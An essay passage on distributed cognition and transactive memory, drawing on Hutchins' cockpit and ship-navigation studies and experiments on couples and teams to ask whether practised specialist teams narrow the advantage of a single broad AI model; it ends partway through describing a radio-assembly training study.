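# Distributed cognition and transactive memory: do teams already think as one mind, and does that narrow the advantage of a single broad AI?

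## The claim that a team can be a mind, and why it matters for AI

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and tools can remember, compute and decide, and that explaining these activities requires studying the system as well as the person. It took shape in cognitive science in the 1980s. Around the same time, social psychologists began to describe transactive memory systems, in which people divide up what they need to remember, know who remembers what, and can get it from each other. A couple has a small one if one partner remembers birthdays and the other remembers bank details. A ship's navigation team has a larger one, and also relies on charts and instruments to hold some of the information it needs. Some researchers go further and argue that a practised team thinks as one mind.

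That claim now matters in practice. Suppose a patient has failing kidneys and a rare genetic disorder, and takes four drugs. A hospital can bring together a kidney specialist, a geneticist and a pharmacologist to discuss the case. It can also give the case to one broad model, meaning an AI model with expert-level knowledge of many fields.

The case for a single broad model is that specialists have to communicate to combine what they know. Suppose the right diagnosis depends on a link between a fact about kidneys and a fact about genes. In a meeting, the kidney specialist has to mention the first fact, perhaps without seeing why it matters, and the geneticist has to recognise how it relates to the second. Either may keep quiet, misunderstand or run out of time. A broad model already has both facts. It may still fail to connect them, but nobody has to guess what a colleague knows.

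Mathematics gives an example of such breadth. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they span most broad areas of mathematics, far more than any one mathematician works in. About 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had given the model some 4,000 problems, and the computing cost was very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. A single agent working from a single prompt, rather than a team of agents, produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Two months earlier, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) had argued that models were not yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because otherwise their speed would have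 produced a flood of results. The October release looks much like that flood. But it covers only one discipline, and nobody gave a team of mathematicians the same problems under the same conditions.

Defenders of teams can reply that a good team is already one system. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) argue in *Distributed Cognition* that social organisation is itself a form of cognitive architecture. On their account, thinking involves information moving and changing form, and a group's organisation largely determines how information moves through it. The gap between two people's heads then has no special importance. The parts of a single brain must also pass signals to one another, and Hollan and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the brain as a society of partly specialised agencies. If three specialists have worked together for ten years, and each knows at once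 whom to ask and how to put the question, then "all the knowledge sits in one system" is nearly as true of them as of a single AI model, though how nearly is disputed.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A human team is a collective intelligence, but it falls well short of superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current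 human groups, so even a large corporation is only a strong case of collective intelligence. A broad AI model has some features of all three kinds. It works faster than people, its owner can run many copies of it, and to the extent that it finds links between fields that no human expert would find, it has some claim to quality superintelligence as well.

Breadth affects how Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence compare, though it is not one of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind should ordinarily match a comparable group of slower ones, because the group has to split its work into parts that can run in parallel, loses more time to communication, and cannot finish any single part as quickly. The guide offers only one counterexample, that groups often include people with diverse knowledge and approaches, and discounts it because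 a single fast system could also take varied approaches at different times. A system with that range was hypothetical when Bostrom's book came out. Broad models now have the variety of knowledge that was the most obvious reason to assemble a team of specialists.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a team a mind may mean any of several things. The weakest claim is that a team achieves more than any of its members. This is often true for ordinary reasons, such as dividing the work. Three students who split an exam into thirds and work in separate rooms will answer more questions in an hour than any of them could alone, but nobody would say they shared a mind.

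A more interesting claim is that a team has cognitive properties that no member has, such as how much it can remember, how quickly it notices an error, or how readily it settles on a wrong idea. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) argued that these properties depend on how the group is organised and cannot be predicted from the properties of its members alone. Two navigation teams with equally able members might differ in how often they catch a bad reading because only one team has a second person who hears the numbers. Such properties are not always desirable. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks that exchanged messages, and found that more communication was not always better.

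The boldest claim is that the team itself has a mind, so that the group perceives, reasons and remembers, even if it is not conscious. The philosopher Robert Wilson (2005), in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, distinguishes this from the weaker claim that individuals think in some ways only when they are part of a group. For example, a person may become irrational in a crowd, but the irrationality is still that person's own. Wilson suspects that some classic writing on collective memory claims that groups have minds but describes only how individuals think in groups. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, are more willing to attribute cognition to groups, and argue that some capacities commonly ascribed to individuals belong to groups too.

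The comparison with AI depends on how much the team achieves, and on whether its organisation gives it abilities that a list of its members' qualifications would not reveal. If it does, reorganising the same people might bring their performance closer to the model's. The question of a group mind can wait, because proving that the hospital team had one would not change the patient's chances.

### What to compare a team with

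Whether a team does well depends on the standard used, and a twelve-question quiz can show how three standards differ. Ana, Ben and Cleo can each answer six of the questions alone: Ana knows 1 to 6, Ben knows 4 to 9, and Cleo knows 1, 2 and 7 to 10. Questions 11 and 12 each require two facts that different people know. For example, question 11 is which of two treaties came first, and Ana knows the date of one while Ben knows the date of the other.

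| Benchmark | Meaning | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | The performance of the most able member working alone | 6 |
| Pooled | The combined output of the same people working alone, with duplicates removed | 10 |
| Full information | The performance of a person, group or model that has everything the members know between them | 12 |

Now suppose the three confer and hand in one sheet with eight correct answers, two more than their best member's score. They still missed two questions that one of them would have answered correctly alone, and both questions they could have solved only by exchanging facts.

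The team can easily beat its best member in this quiz because the three know different things, so colleagues can supply answers that Ana lacks. That advantage disappears when everyone has the same information. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared 196 groups of three with 234 people who worked alone on assigning students to rooms to satisfy preferences and constraints. The groups found better solutions than an individual picked at random, but slightly worse ones than the top scorer from a comparable trio of individuals. On the most complex versions, they were as fast as the fastest individual. The task required no specialist knowledge, so it is weak evidence about specialists, but it suggests that conversation and extra hands are not enough to make a team's solutions better than its best member's.

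When people recall things together, they usually fall short of the pooled benchmark, which psychologists call collaborative inhibition. This is odder, since the members need only repeat what they would have written alone. *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* (Guynn, 2024) gives the example of three people who remember three, four and five different items when alone, twelve in all, but only nine as a group. The best-supported explanation is that other people's answers disrupt each person's preferred way of searching memory. Ana might fail to recall the answer to question 3 for this reason, and nobody else could supply it. The group can get question 10 wrong for a different reason, which is that only Cleo has the right answer, the other two favour a plausible wrong one, and the sheet has room for one answer. A group could in principle beat the pool if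 one person's remark jogged another's memory, but Guynn notes that experiments have not generally found this.

The full-information benchmark is even harder to meet in the quiz, because it includes answers that people can reach only by combining what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied decisions with this structure. In one, four participants choose a place of refuge, and all four know that a bridge leads to one of the three candidates. One participant also knows that the river stands just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts. On tasks like this, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts from the start chose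 correctly 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed a little over half of the gap.

A broad model that has read the whole case is in roughly the same position as a fully informed person, so full information is the most informative benchmark for the comparison with AI. Li and colleagues also ran 65 tasks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. When the researchers divided the facts among several agents and let them confer, accuracy was 30.1%. The agents reasoned well enough when they had the facts, so the problem was getting the facts shared.

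Those figures can't safely be applied directly to a hospital. Most of the tasks came from a screening process that kept only those that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. This guaranteed a wide gap between full and partial information before discussion began. The researchers also did not tell the agents that their information differed, whereas a geneticist and a pharmacologist know that they have different training. The facts were details of a case rather than years of expertise. A broad model has the expertise built in, but it needs the patient's details just as a team does, and it will not know something a nurse knows if that never reaches the file. The human evidence is also limited, since most of it comes from pairs and small teams, and applying it to a whole hospital or company requires a further inference.

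### Where the idea came from

The idea of a group mind was first popular between about 1870 and 1920. Wilson recounts that European writers in the decades after the Paris Commune saw the crowd as a new kind of social entity with its own psychology. Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895), the most enduring of their books, was among those that portrayed this psychology as emotional, unconscious and potentially uncontrollable. Émile Durkheim, Wilhelm Wundt and William McDougall took a more favourable view, crediting groups with cultural achievements beyond the reach of individuals. Biologists had a parallel tradition, and in 1911 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler described the ant colony as an organism. The theory then fell from favour, and psychology continued mainly as the science of the individual mind.

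The idea returned in the 1980s, with much more attention to how it might work. In 1985 the social psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues published work on how couples divide the job of remembering. Hutchins came to the subject partly by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam plant, but he spent the last hours of the trip on the navigation bridge, where the team's work caught his attention. When he went back to sea in 1984, he still meant to study how individuals think. He realized only after that first period of research how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the team. He later took the same approach to airline cockpits, where an observer can follow each step of the work shared by a few people and their instruments.

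## How a cockpit remembers: cognition spread across people and instruments

One of these cockpit studies, Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), follows the small job of remembering the speeds at which a landing airliner must change the shape of its wings. The airliner is a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. Hutchins asked about the whole cockpit what a cognitive psychologist would ask about one person, which is how it represents the information and what happens to each representation on the way to an action. A representation here is anything that carries information in a usable form, such as a number on a card, a spoken word, the position of a pointer or a memory. Many of a cockpit's representations can be observed directly, whereas a psychologist has to infer what is in someone's head.

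An airliner's wings suit fast flight. At low speed they produce too little lift, and the aircraft stalls and abruptly loses height. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats from the front edge of each wing and flaps from the back edge, which enlarge the wing and increase its lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall and is higher for a heavier aircraft. Fast air puts heavy loads on slats and flaps, so the crew can't extend them fully early on and has to make each change close to the right speed. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot not flying talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates the remaining systems.

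### From a weight to a wing setting

The work begins 25 to 30 minutes before landing. In Hutchins's example, a display on the fuel panel gives the aircraft's gross weight as 121,600 pounds. The cockpit carries a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot not flying opens it at the card for 122,000. The pilot only has to match the weight to get the right speeds, because engineers worked them out beforehand and they are printed on the same card. The pilot then posts the card where both pilots can see it, and where it also records which weight the crew settled on.

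Next, the pilot not flying reads the speeds aloud. This turns print into speech, which doesn't last but leaves the other pilot's eyes free. The pilot flying repeats the numbers back. Both pilots then slide small markers called speed bugs around the edges of their own airspeed dials, which turns the numbers into positions. This step probably demands the most of the pilots' own memories, because they have to hold a speed in mind, find it on the scale and count the unlabelled ticks.

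| Marker | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats extended and flaps retracted |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats extended and flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with slats extended and flaps at 40 degrees |

The markers then sit untouched for ten to fifteen minutes. As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves anticlockwise towards the marker at 227. The pilot flying sees the gap closing and calls for the first change, slats out, turning the needle's position into a spoken instruction. The other pilot matches the words to a label beside the flap handle and moves the handle there, and the slats extend. The crew does the same as the needle approaches the later markers. The weight shown on the fuel panel therefore determines the speeds at which the crew changes the shape of the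 wing.

Without the markers, a pilot at 235 knots would have to recall the figure 227 and the wing setting that went with it, read the needle and compare the two numbers. The markers let the pilot simply see that the needle is close to one of them. The pilot still has to recall the wing settings, because the dial doesn't label them. Hutchins argues that pilots learn to see the stretches between markers as regions, each with its own setting, much as a driver sees the red part of a fuel gauge as "nearly empty".

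A fifth marker, which is orange, replaces arithmetic in the same way. On the final approach it sits at the target speed, and the pilot not flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. The pilot doesn't have to subtract to check this, because the base of the marker is about ten knots wide. If its centre is at 128, it covers the dial from 123 to 133, so the pilot can see whether the speed is within five knots of 128 by checking whether the needle points at the marker. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar dial, on the Boeing 757 and 767, told Hutchins that it did not fix the width of the base. The drawings kept the marker narrow enough never to hide more than one of the large ticks, which are ten knots apart, and pilots discovered for themselves that they could use it to check the five-knot limit. When the speed does drift, the pilot not flying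 says something like "five knots fast", and the pilot flying gets the information without looking away from the approach.

### What the arrangement protects against

The same speeds are now on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, and the crew has several chances to compare them. The pilot not flying can hear a wrong number when the other pilot repeats it. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats are out before slowing further, when they may notice that their first markers disagree. The final checklist requires each pilot to compare both dials with the card. The rule that one pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle also provides a check, though it was probably introduced to let the pilot flying keep both hands on the controls.

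However, several copies of a number are not independent evidence that it is right. If the pilot not flying opens the booklet at the wrong card, the read-back will be correct, the dials will match and both pilots will remember the same wrong speeds. They can catch the mistake only by comparing the weight shown on the card with the weight display. The card usually sits a few inches below the display, which makes the comparison easier.

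The markers also let the crew work out the speeds when they have time. The cockpit is fairly quiet half an hour before landing, but later the pilots have to monitor the flight path, the runway and the radio as well as the speed. A pilot can forget a number when a controller calls with new instructions. Hutchins points out that because a marker stays where the pilot put it, the delay between working out a speed and using it hardly matters.

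Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people often do, because pilots who set these markers do not remember the speeds any better afterwards. The markers let the crew get the same result by a different process, which needs less of the pilots' memory. On his account, the cockpit does the remembering, partly by means of the markers.

If both pilots forgot all four numbers a minute after setting the markers, they could still change the wing's shape on time, provided they knew what the markers stood for. But if someone knocked the first marker from 227 to 207, a pilot who was going by the marker by then might call for the slats too late, even after memorising the right number perfectly. So anyone who wants to predict when a crew will lose track of its speeds has to study the dial as well as the pilots.

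A sceptic can accept all this and still say that only the pilots remember anything, just as a shopping list does not remember what is written on it. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* attributes roughly this view to the philosopher Robert Rupert, who holds that thinking depends heavily on things outside the head but does not include them. Both sides would point to the same markers and glances to explain how the crew got its speeds right.

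### Fixing a ship's position

The navigation teams that Hutchins studied on US Navy ships spread a larger calculation over more people. If a lighthouse lies in the direction 040 degrees from the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs back from the lighthouse at that angle. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Out at sea one person usually navigates alone, but near land the crew needs a new position every few minutes, which can be too much work for one person. In *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*, Charles Bazerman describes a team of up to ten people who usually repeated the whole cycle every three minutes.

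Two bearing takers on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks between them through telescopic sights with a compass scale, which turns a view of the coast into three numbers. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and says them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a protractor-like tool and draws a line on the chart. The three lines rarely meet at one point, so they form a small triangle, and the crew takes the ship to be inside it. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water. Blomberg quotes an earlier account by Hutchins in which each of these transformations is trivial for the person who performs it, but together, in the right order, they compute the ship's position. Bazerman adds that no one is ever aware of everything that is going on.

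The third line helps catch mistakes. Two lines that are not parallel always cross somewhere, so a wrong bearing would give a wrong position that looked fine. With three lines, a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger, and the plotter can see that something is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins found in *Learning from Error* that such checks mattered a great deal. The teams they watched on several ships made surprisingly many errors, but caught and corrected virtually all of them before anyone outside the team could have noticed. Errors that a team misses are also hard for an observer to count, so the true share caught may be lower.

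Seifert and Hutchins say that catching a colleague's error requires a chance to see or hear it, enough knowledge to recognise it, spare attention, and often a different way of looking at the task. A bearing taker may read off "040" as three digits without thinking about where 040 points. The plotter has to turn the digits into a direction, so is more likely to notice that the direction is absurd. The Navy's career ladder also helps, though Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this. Sailors start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so whoever receives a suspicious number has usually done the job that produced it and can often guess what went wrong.

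These protections take effort that could go into the work itself. Some ships assign a qualified navigator to watch the others and do none of the calculation. If that person joined in, the team might make fewer errors but would probably miss more of those it made. Under the stress of a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention left for noticing anyone else's. Much of the checking depends on team members having overlapping knowledge, even though the overlap looks wasteful on a list of qualifications.

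### When the gyrocompass failed

A speed card is useful only for a problem that someone foresaw. On one ship, Hutchins saw what a team did when its usual method stopped working. The ship was entering harbour when an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass, which gives directions relative to true north. While it worked, the bearing takers could read a landmark's true direction straight off the scale. Without it, a crew has to calculate that direction:

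true bearing = magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation + the landmark's angle from the bow

Deviation is the compass error that the ship's own metal and equipment cause, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. Either can be negative. If the compass reads 200 degrees, deviation is 2, variation is 14 and the lighthouse is 60 degrees to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 276 degrees.

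How people divide this sum affects how much work it takes. Working out three landmarks separately takes nine additions. But the first three terms are the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment. If one person adds those terms once, using two additions, and another adds each landmark's angle to the result, the total falls to five. This division works only if the second person starts the sum where the first stopped.

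Hutchins (1991) reports in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that, after a rather disorderly search, the team settled into a stable new way of working that might have pleased a designer. Members thought out some of it consciously, but the division of mental work arose without anyone reflecting on it, because each person adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own part of the job. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, although they may have understood it afterwards.

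An organisation can discover a new arrangement through small adjustments between its members. If I hand you a half-finished sum in an awkward form, you may ask for it differently next time, and after enough such adjustments the parts fit together even if neither of us could describe the whole arrangement. The crew's experience is good evidence that a team can have useful abilities that a description of each member alone would miss, but it comes from one crew and one breakdown. Another crew might have settled on a worse arrangement, or taken longer to find a good one while the ship was still moving.

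### How much the studies can establish

Hutchins's cockpit paper describes how a task works, in what he calls a somewhat stylised account. He based it on more than 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits, recordings of crews in simulators, manuals and his own pilot training. But he did not compare crews with and without markers, or measure how often either kind made mistakes. He probably learned little about failure from his flights, since he never saw a crew fail to work out and set its approach speeds. He therefore makes a strong case about where the speeds are stored, but leaves open how much safer this arrangement is than an alternative.

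The task is also narrow, and crews perform it on every flight. Regulations or airline rules require nearly every step. That makes it risky to infer that two pilots, or three doctors, could combine their knowledge as smoothly on a problem they had never seen. The shipboard breakdown is more encouraging, but even there everyone knew the answer had to be a position on a chart.

Much of the intelligence in both settings came from people who were absent. Engineers had calculated the speeds, and generations of mapmakers and instrument makers had given the Navy crew its methods. *Cognition in the Wild* compares these methods with those of Micronesian navigators, who cross open ocean without charts. They track islands against the movement of the stars, and imagine an island where none is in sight. Hutchins argues that one description of the underlying computation fits both traditions, although they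 carry it out very differently. What a navigator has to keep in mind depends on the tools and methods passed down by earlier navigators.

Hutchins would count this inherited work as part of the system, since it spreads cognition over time as well as over people. That is reasonable, but it affects the comparison between a team and a broad model. A hospital's equivalent of a speed card is a table that gives the right dose of a drug for each level of kidney function, which lets a doctor use a pharmacologist's work without the pharmacologist being present. For a patient with failing kidneys, a rare genetic disorder and four drugs, there may be no such table, and the team then has to do the kind of thinking that the cockpit crew could leave to the engineers.

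The sociologist Bruno Latour, who admired the book, anticipated a related objection in the same set of reviews. A traditional psychologist might accept that routine navigation is spread across people and tools, but insist that Galileo's kind of thinking happened in his head. Latour replied that historians of science had found the same pattern in discovery, with laboratories and instruments doing much of what people credit to genius. He criticised Hutchins for neglecting their work. The ship and cockpit studies are mostly about applying knowledge and offer much less evidence about producing it, whether or not Latour is right about Galileo.

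### Does the cognitive language add anything?

Graham Button, a researcher at Xerox, doubted that Hutchins needed cognitive science. In his *Book Review* (Button, 1997), he praised the descriptions of navigation but argued that they would be just as convincing without the talk of computation and cognitive properties. Similarly, if we say only that the pilots look up some speeds, set some markers, and later use the markers to decide when to extend the flaps, nothing seems to be missing from the description.

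The cognitive language adds a set of questions. Someone who thinks of the markers as a memory will ask how long it lasts, what could corrupt it, who can read it and whether they need their eyes or their ears. These questions can lead to specific predictions that an experiment could test. For example, Seifert and Hutchins noticed that the bearing takers' compass display showed only part of the circle, and suggested that showing all 360 degrees would remind them that the digits stood for a direction and so help them catch more of their own errors. A good observer might have had the same idea without any theory, so Button's point has some merit.

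Blomberg also questions where the system ends. He reads Hutchins as drawing the boundary where little information flows, so that parts that exchange a lot belong together. But the bearing takers send the rest of the team only a few digits over a telephone line, so by that standard they look like separate systems rather than parts of one. Blomberg does not rule out a better criterion. He also reports the researcher Mark Perry's suggestion that analysts draw the boundaries for convenience and that the whole approach is a tool for describing work. Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers, think the approach suits highly structured settings with a clear overall goal, which a ship entering harbour has and many organisations lack.

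The bearing taker's telephone line worked because the whole crew knew they needed three digits. A specialist who can pass on only a few words at a time has a similarly narrow channel, but nobody has decided in advance which words the specialist's colleagues will need.

### From the cockpit to the culture around it

Hutchins later made his theory broader and more modest. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013), he describes distributed cognition as a way of looking at all thinking, including what happens among the neurons of one brain. He writes that this perspective makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could prove or disprove it, though researchers can test hypotheses that it suggests. Calling a practised team one cognitive system is therefore partly a choice about how to describe it, and cannot show that the team remembers more or decides better than the same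 people would by other means.

Hutchins also shifted from studying single settings, such as a cockpit, to studying what he calls cultural-cognitive ecosystems, the webs of practices, tools and habits that such settings draw on. His plainest example is a queue. People waiting in a shop don't each have to remember who arrived before whom if they stand in line, because their positions record the order, and anyone who leaves the line drops out of the record. This works only because everyone has learned to see a row of people as an order of service. Pilots draw on a similar habit when they read a dial. He counts 18 scales on one side of an MD-80's instrument panel, and someone who has learned to read one of them can learn the others more easily.

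This shift makes it harder to say what belongs to a particular team. Two pilots who have never met can set their speeds together because commercial aviation has given them the same training, instruments and language. Their success is weak evidence that people need years together before they can work as one system, at least when the task is this standardised. A hospital that wanted to copy the cockpit would need shared training and language as well as better displays.

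Hutchins presents most of his ideas about these ecosystems as conjectures, but newer instruments let him observe a crew more closely than he could in the 1980s. His group put eye trackers on two qualified pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator. While the first officer read the next part of the route from a chart, the captain was already looking at the blank space on the computer screen where that entry would go. The first officer then looked at the same space and prepared to type. Hutchins argues that such coordination affects how likely a crew is to notice an alert or catch an error. But the episode lasted only a few seconds, and to test the idea he would need to compare many crews and count what they missed.

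## Knowing who knows what: how transactive memory works

Two pilots who have never met can rely on each other because their industry sets what each of them has to know. Most teams have to find out for themselves who knows what. A doctor who joins a new ward learns over a few weeks that one colleague remembers which drugs interact, another can get a scan done on a Friday afternoon, and a third sounds sure about both but is often wrong. Psychologists use the term "directory" for this knowledge of who knows what in a group.

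Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, warn against treating the directory as the whole transactive memory system. The members also have to know different things and be able to get that knowledge from each other. Three pharmacologists with identical training may know exactly what the others know, but they have little reason to ask each other anything.

### One fact on its way through a team

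*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) compares people with computers that share what they store. Some computers do this by reading from and writing to a single memory. A broad model is roughly in that position, since all its knowledge is in one place. People can't share a memory this way, because nothing connects their brains. They are more like computers with separate memories, each with a brief directory of what the others hold. A computer that lacks some information looks up which other computer has it. This works reliably only if the directories are up to date.

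Wegner (1995) named three processes that a group needs for transactive memory. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means getting each item to the member who should remember it. Retrieval coordination means using the directory to plan how to find an item.

In the earlier team of a kidney specialist, a geneticist and a pharmacologist, the kidney specialist has noticed over several cases that the pharmacologist answers questions about doses quickly and correctly, and has added this to a mental directory of who knows what. One morning the kidney specialist receives a safety notice that a common drug builds up to dangerous levels in people with a certain gene variant. The kidney specialist allocates this fact to the pharmacologist by forwarding the notice, without trying to memorise it. Two months later the geneticist finds the variant in a patient who takes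 four drugs. The geneticist has never seen the notice, but knows to take drug questions to the pharmacologist, and asks whether the variant affects any of the four. The pharmacologist remembers the notice, and the team changes the prescription.

Only one of the three had to remember the notice for the whole team to use it. The geneticist also gained a new directory entry by learning that the pharmacologist keeps up with genetic warnings. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, describe how this process reinforces itself. Colleagues send new information on a topic to the person they regard as its expert, who then knows more about it and is sent still more. So a directory can become more accurate partly because people learn more about the topics they are listed under.

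### Where directory entries come from

The kidney specialist learned about the pharmacologist's expertise by watching. Wegner and colleagues describe other ways to learn who knows what, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Source | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | A stranger's age or sex suggests what they know | The stranger doesn't fit the stereotype, and nobody asks the person who does know |
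| Agreement | One partner agrees to pay the bills, and becomes the source for anything financial | The partner accepted the job but never learned the details |
| Observed expertise | A partner who likes the zoo probably knows about animals | Enthusiasm passes for knowledge, and almost anyone looks expert to a person who knows nothing |
| Access to information | Whoever took the phone call about the party knows the details | The person who heard first may have an older version than the person who heard last |

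Strangers can use stereotypes as a first guess about who knows what. In their 1991 study, Wegner and colleagues paired people with strangers and asked each person whether they or a typical person of the opposite sex would know more about each of seven topics. The pairs agreed on an average of 4.04 topics, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. Dating couples, who judged their actual partners, agreed on 5.52. Partners who agree may still share the same false belief about who knows more.

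A false belief about who knows what can also become true. Lewis and Herndon cite an experiment in which people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partners knew, and the guesses affected who took responsibility for what. If a man assumes his partner knows about food and leaves the subject to her, she may well end up knowing more about it than he does.

Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, suggest that a useful directory entry links a person to an expertise and to the task that needs it. "Good with computers" is a poor entry if the task is to repair a damaged database. They also distinguish how accurate a group's directories are from how far members agree on them and whether members take part in the arrangement. Everyone on a team may agree that Ben is the expert on tax law, even though he stopped following it years ago. Or he may be the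 expert but not realise that colleagues are counting on him to read the new regulations.

### What couples remember together

The best-known test of the theory used 59 couples at a Texas university who had been dating for at least three months. Wegner and colleagues paired some people with their own partner and others with someone of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences, four to a card, for 30 seconds per card. Each sentence contained an underlined word or phrase from one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. The pairs could not talk while they studied, but they expected a joint memory test.

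The researchers let some pairs divide the work however they liked. In the other pairs, they told one partner to remember certain categories and the other to remember the rest. To keep this division realistic, they copied it from the expertise an earlier participant had reported, so it matched the pair's own expertise only by chance. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separately wrote down every underlined item they could recall. A pair scored a point for each item that either partner remembered.

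| | No assigned specialties | Assigned specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Left to themselves, the couples remembered nearly four more items than the strangers. Assigned specialties cost the couples almost eight items and gave the strangers a small gain, which was not statistically significant. (Elsewhere the paper gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, without explaining the difference.)

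The couples' drop is better evidence for the theory than their lead because it was much clearer. The lead only just passed a one-tailed significance test, the more lenient kind, and Wegner and colleagues call it not particularly robust. To explain the drop, they reason that a new filing system does little harm to someone who had none, but interferes with one already in use. So the couples must have had some way of sharing the task that they had never needed to discuss. General annoyance at the instructions is a less likely explanation, because couples with assigned specialties did no worse on the jigsaw.

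It is less clear that the couples divided the list between them. Partners without assigned specialties recalled an average of 18.90 items each and 31.40 different items between them, so about 6.4 items must have been on both lists. If each partner had remembered 18.90 of the 64 items at random, they would have had about 5.6 in common, and a couple that split the work should have had fewer. Some items were probably easy for everyone, which would raise the overlap and could hide a modest division of labour. But the researchers also attributed the couples' lead to each partner remembering more, and found no difference in how much partners duplicated each other.

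When the researchers assigned specialties, couples fell most clearly behind strangers on items that were both within a person's own reported expertise and assigned to that person. People working with their own partner recalled 17% of these items, against 28% for people working with a stranger. This fits poorly with the idea of two clashing systems, which implies that assigned specialties should do least harm where they agree with a couple's usual arrangement. Wegner and colleagues compare the effect with a tennis stroke that falters when the player starts to analyse it. They had not predicted this result, and it came from only 21 pairs.

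The experiment also left out retrieval, because the partners wrote their answers separately and could not ask each other for information. The scores are pooled benchmarks, like those in the quiz about Ana, Ben and Cleo, and they avoid the losses that usually occur when people recall things together. They show what the partners had learned between them, but not whether one could have retrieved that information from the other.

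### Asking a partner

In experiments reported in *Communication, Learning, and Retrieval in Transactive Memory-Systems* (Hollingshead, 1998), psychologist Andrea Hollingshead had couples and pairs of strangers learn words from six categories and later recall them together. When partners could not talk while learning, couples recalled more than strangers, as in the 1991 study, but when they could talk, strangers recalled more.

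Conversation probably helps strangers because it lets them agree on who will learn what. Couples have less to gain from this, and talking may disrupt an arrangement that works best unspoken, much as assigning specialties did. If so, a short planning conversation could provide much of what a couple gains from shared history. That is encouraging for hospitals that assemble a new team for each difficult case. But learning a word list is easy to plan, because the categories are obvious and both partners can see all of them.

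Pairs also remembered more when they could talk during both learning and recall, or during neither. An arrangement that people make in silence may be hard to use in conversation, and vice versa.

Hollingshead's other study from that year, *Retrieval-Processes in Transactive Memory-Systems* (Hollingshead, 1998), examined retrieval by having pairs answer knowledge questions together. Couples sitting face to face did better than strangers sitting face to face, and better than couples who could communicate only through a computer. The face-to-face couples were particularly good at questions that only one partner had been able to answer beforehand, because they could tell which of them was right. In a second experiment, couples did better if they could see each other's nonverbal signals or hear each other's voices than if they could do neither.

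So retrieval involves judging an answer as well as finding someone to give it. A person who knows you well can hear when you say "Paris" slightly more slowly than usual, which may mean you are less sure. Colleagues who type messages to each other lose most of that information unless they state how sure they are. In the earlier quiz, Ana and Ben would have known from a directory to take Cleo seriously on the subject of question 10, and they might have been able to tell from her tone of voice whether she was guessing.

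### Building radios

Couples have months or years to build their directories. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether work groups could do it in an hour. They taught 90 business students to build the AM part of a transistor radio by fitting dozens of components into a circuit board and wiring them together. Half trained in groups of three that shared one practice radio, and half trained individually with a radio each. A week later, the students who had trained together worked in the same groups, while those who had trained alone worked in threes with people they were meeting for the first time. Each group wrote down the procedure from memory and then built a radio without looking at its notes.

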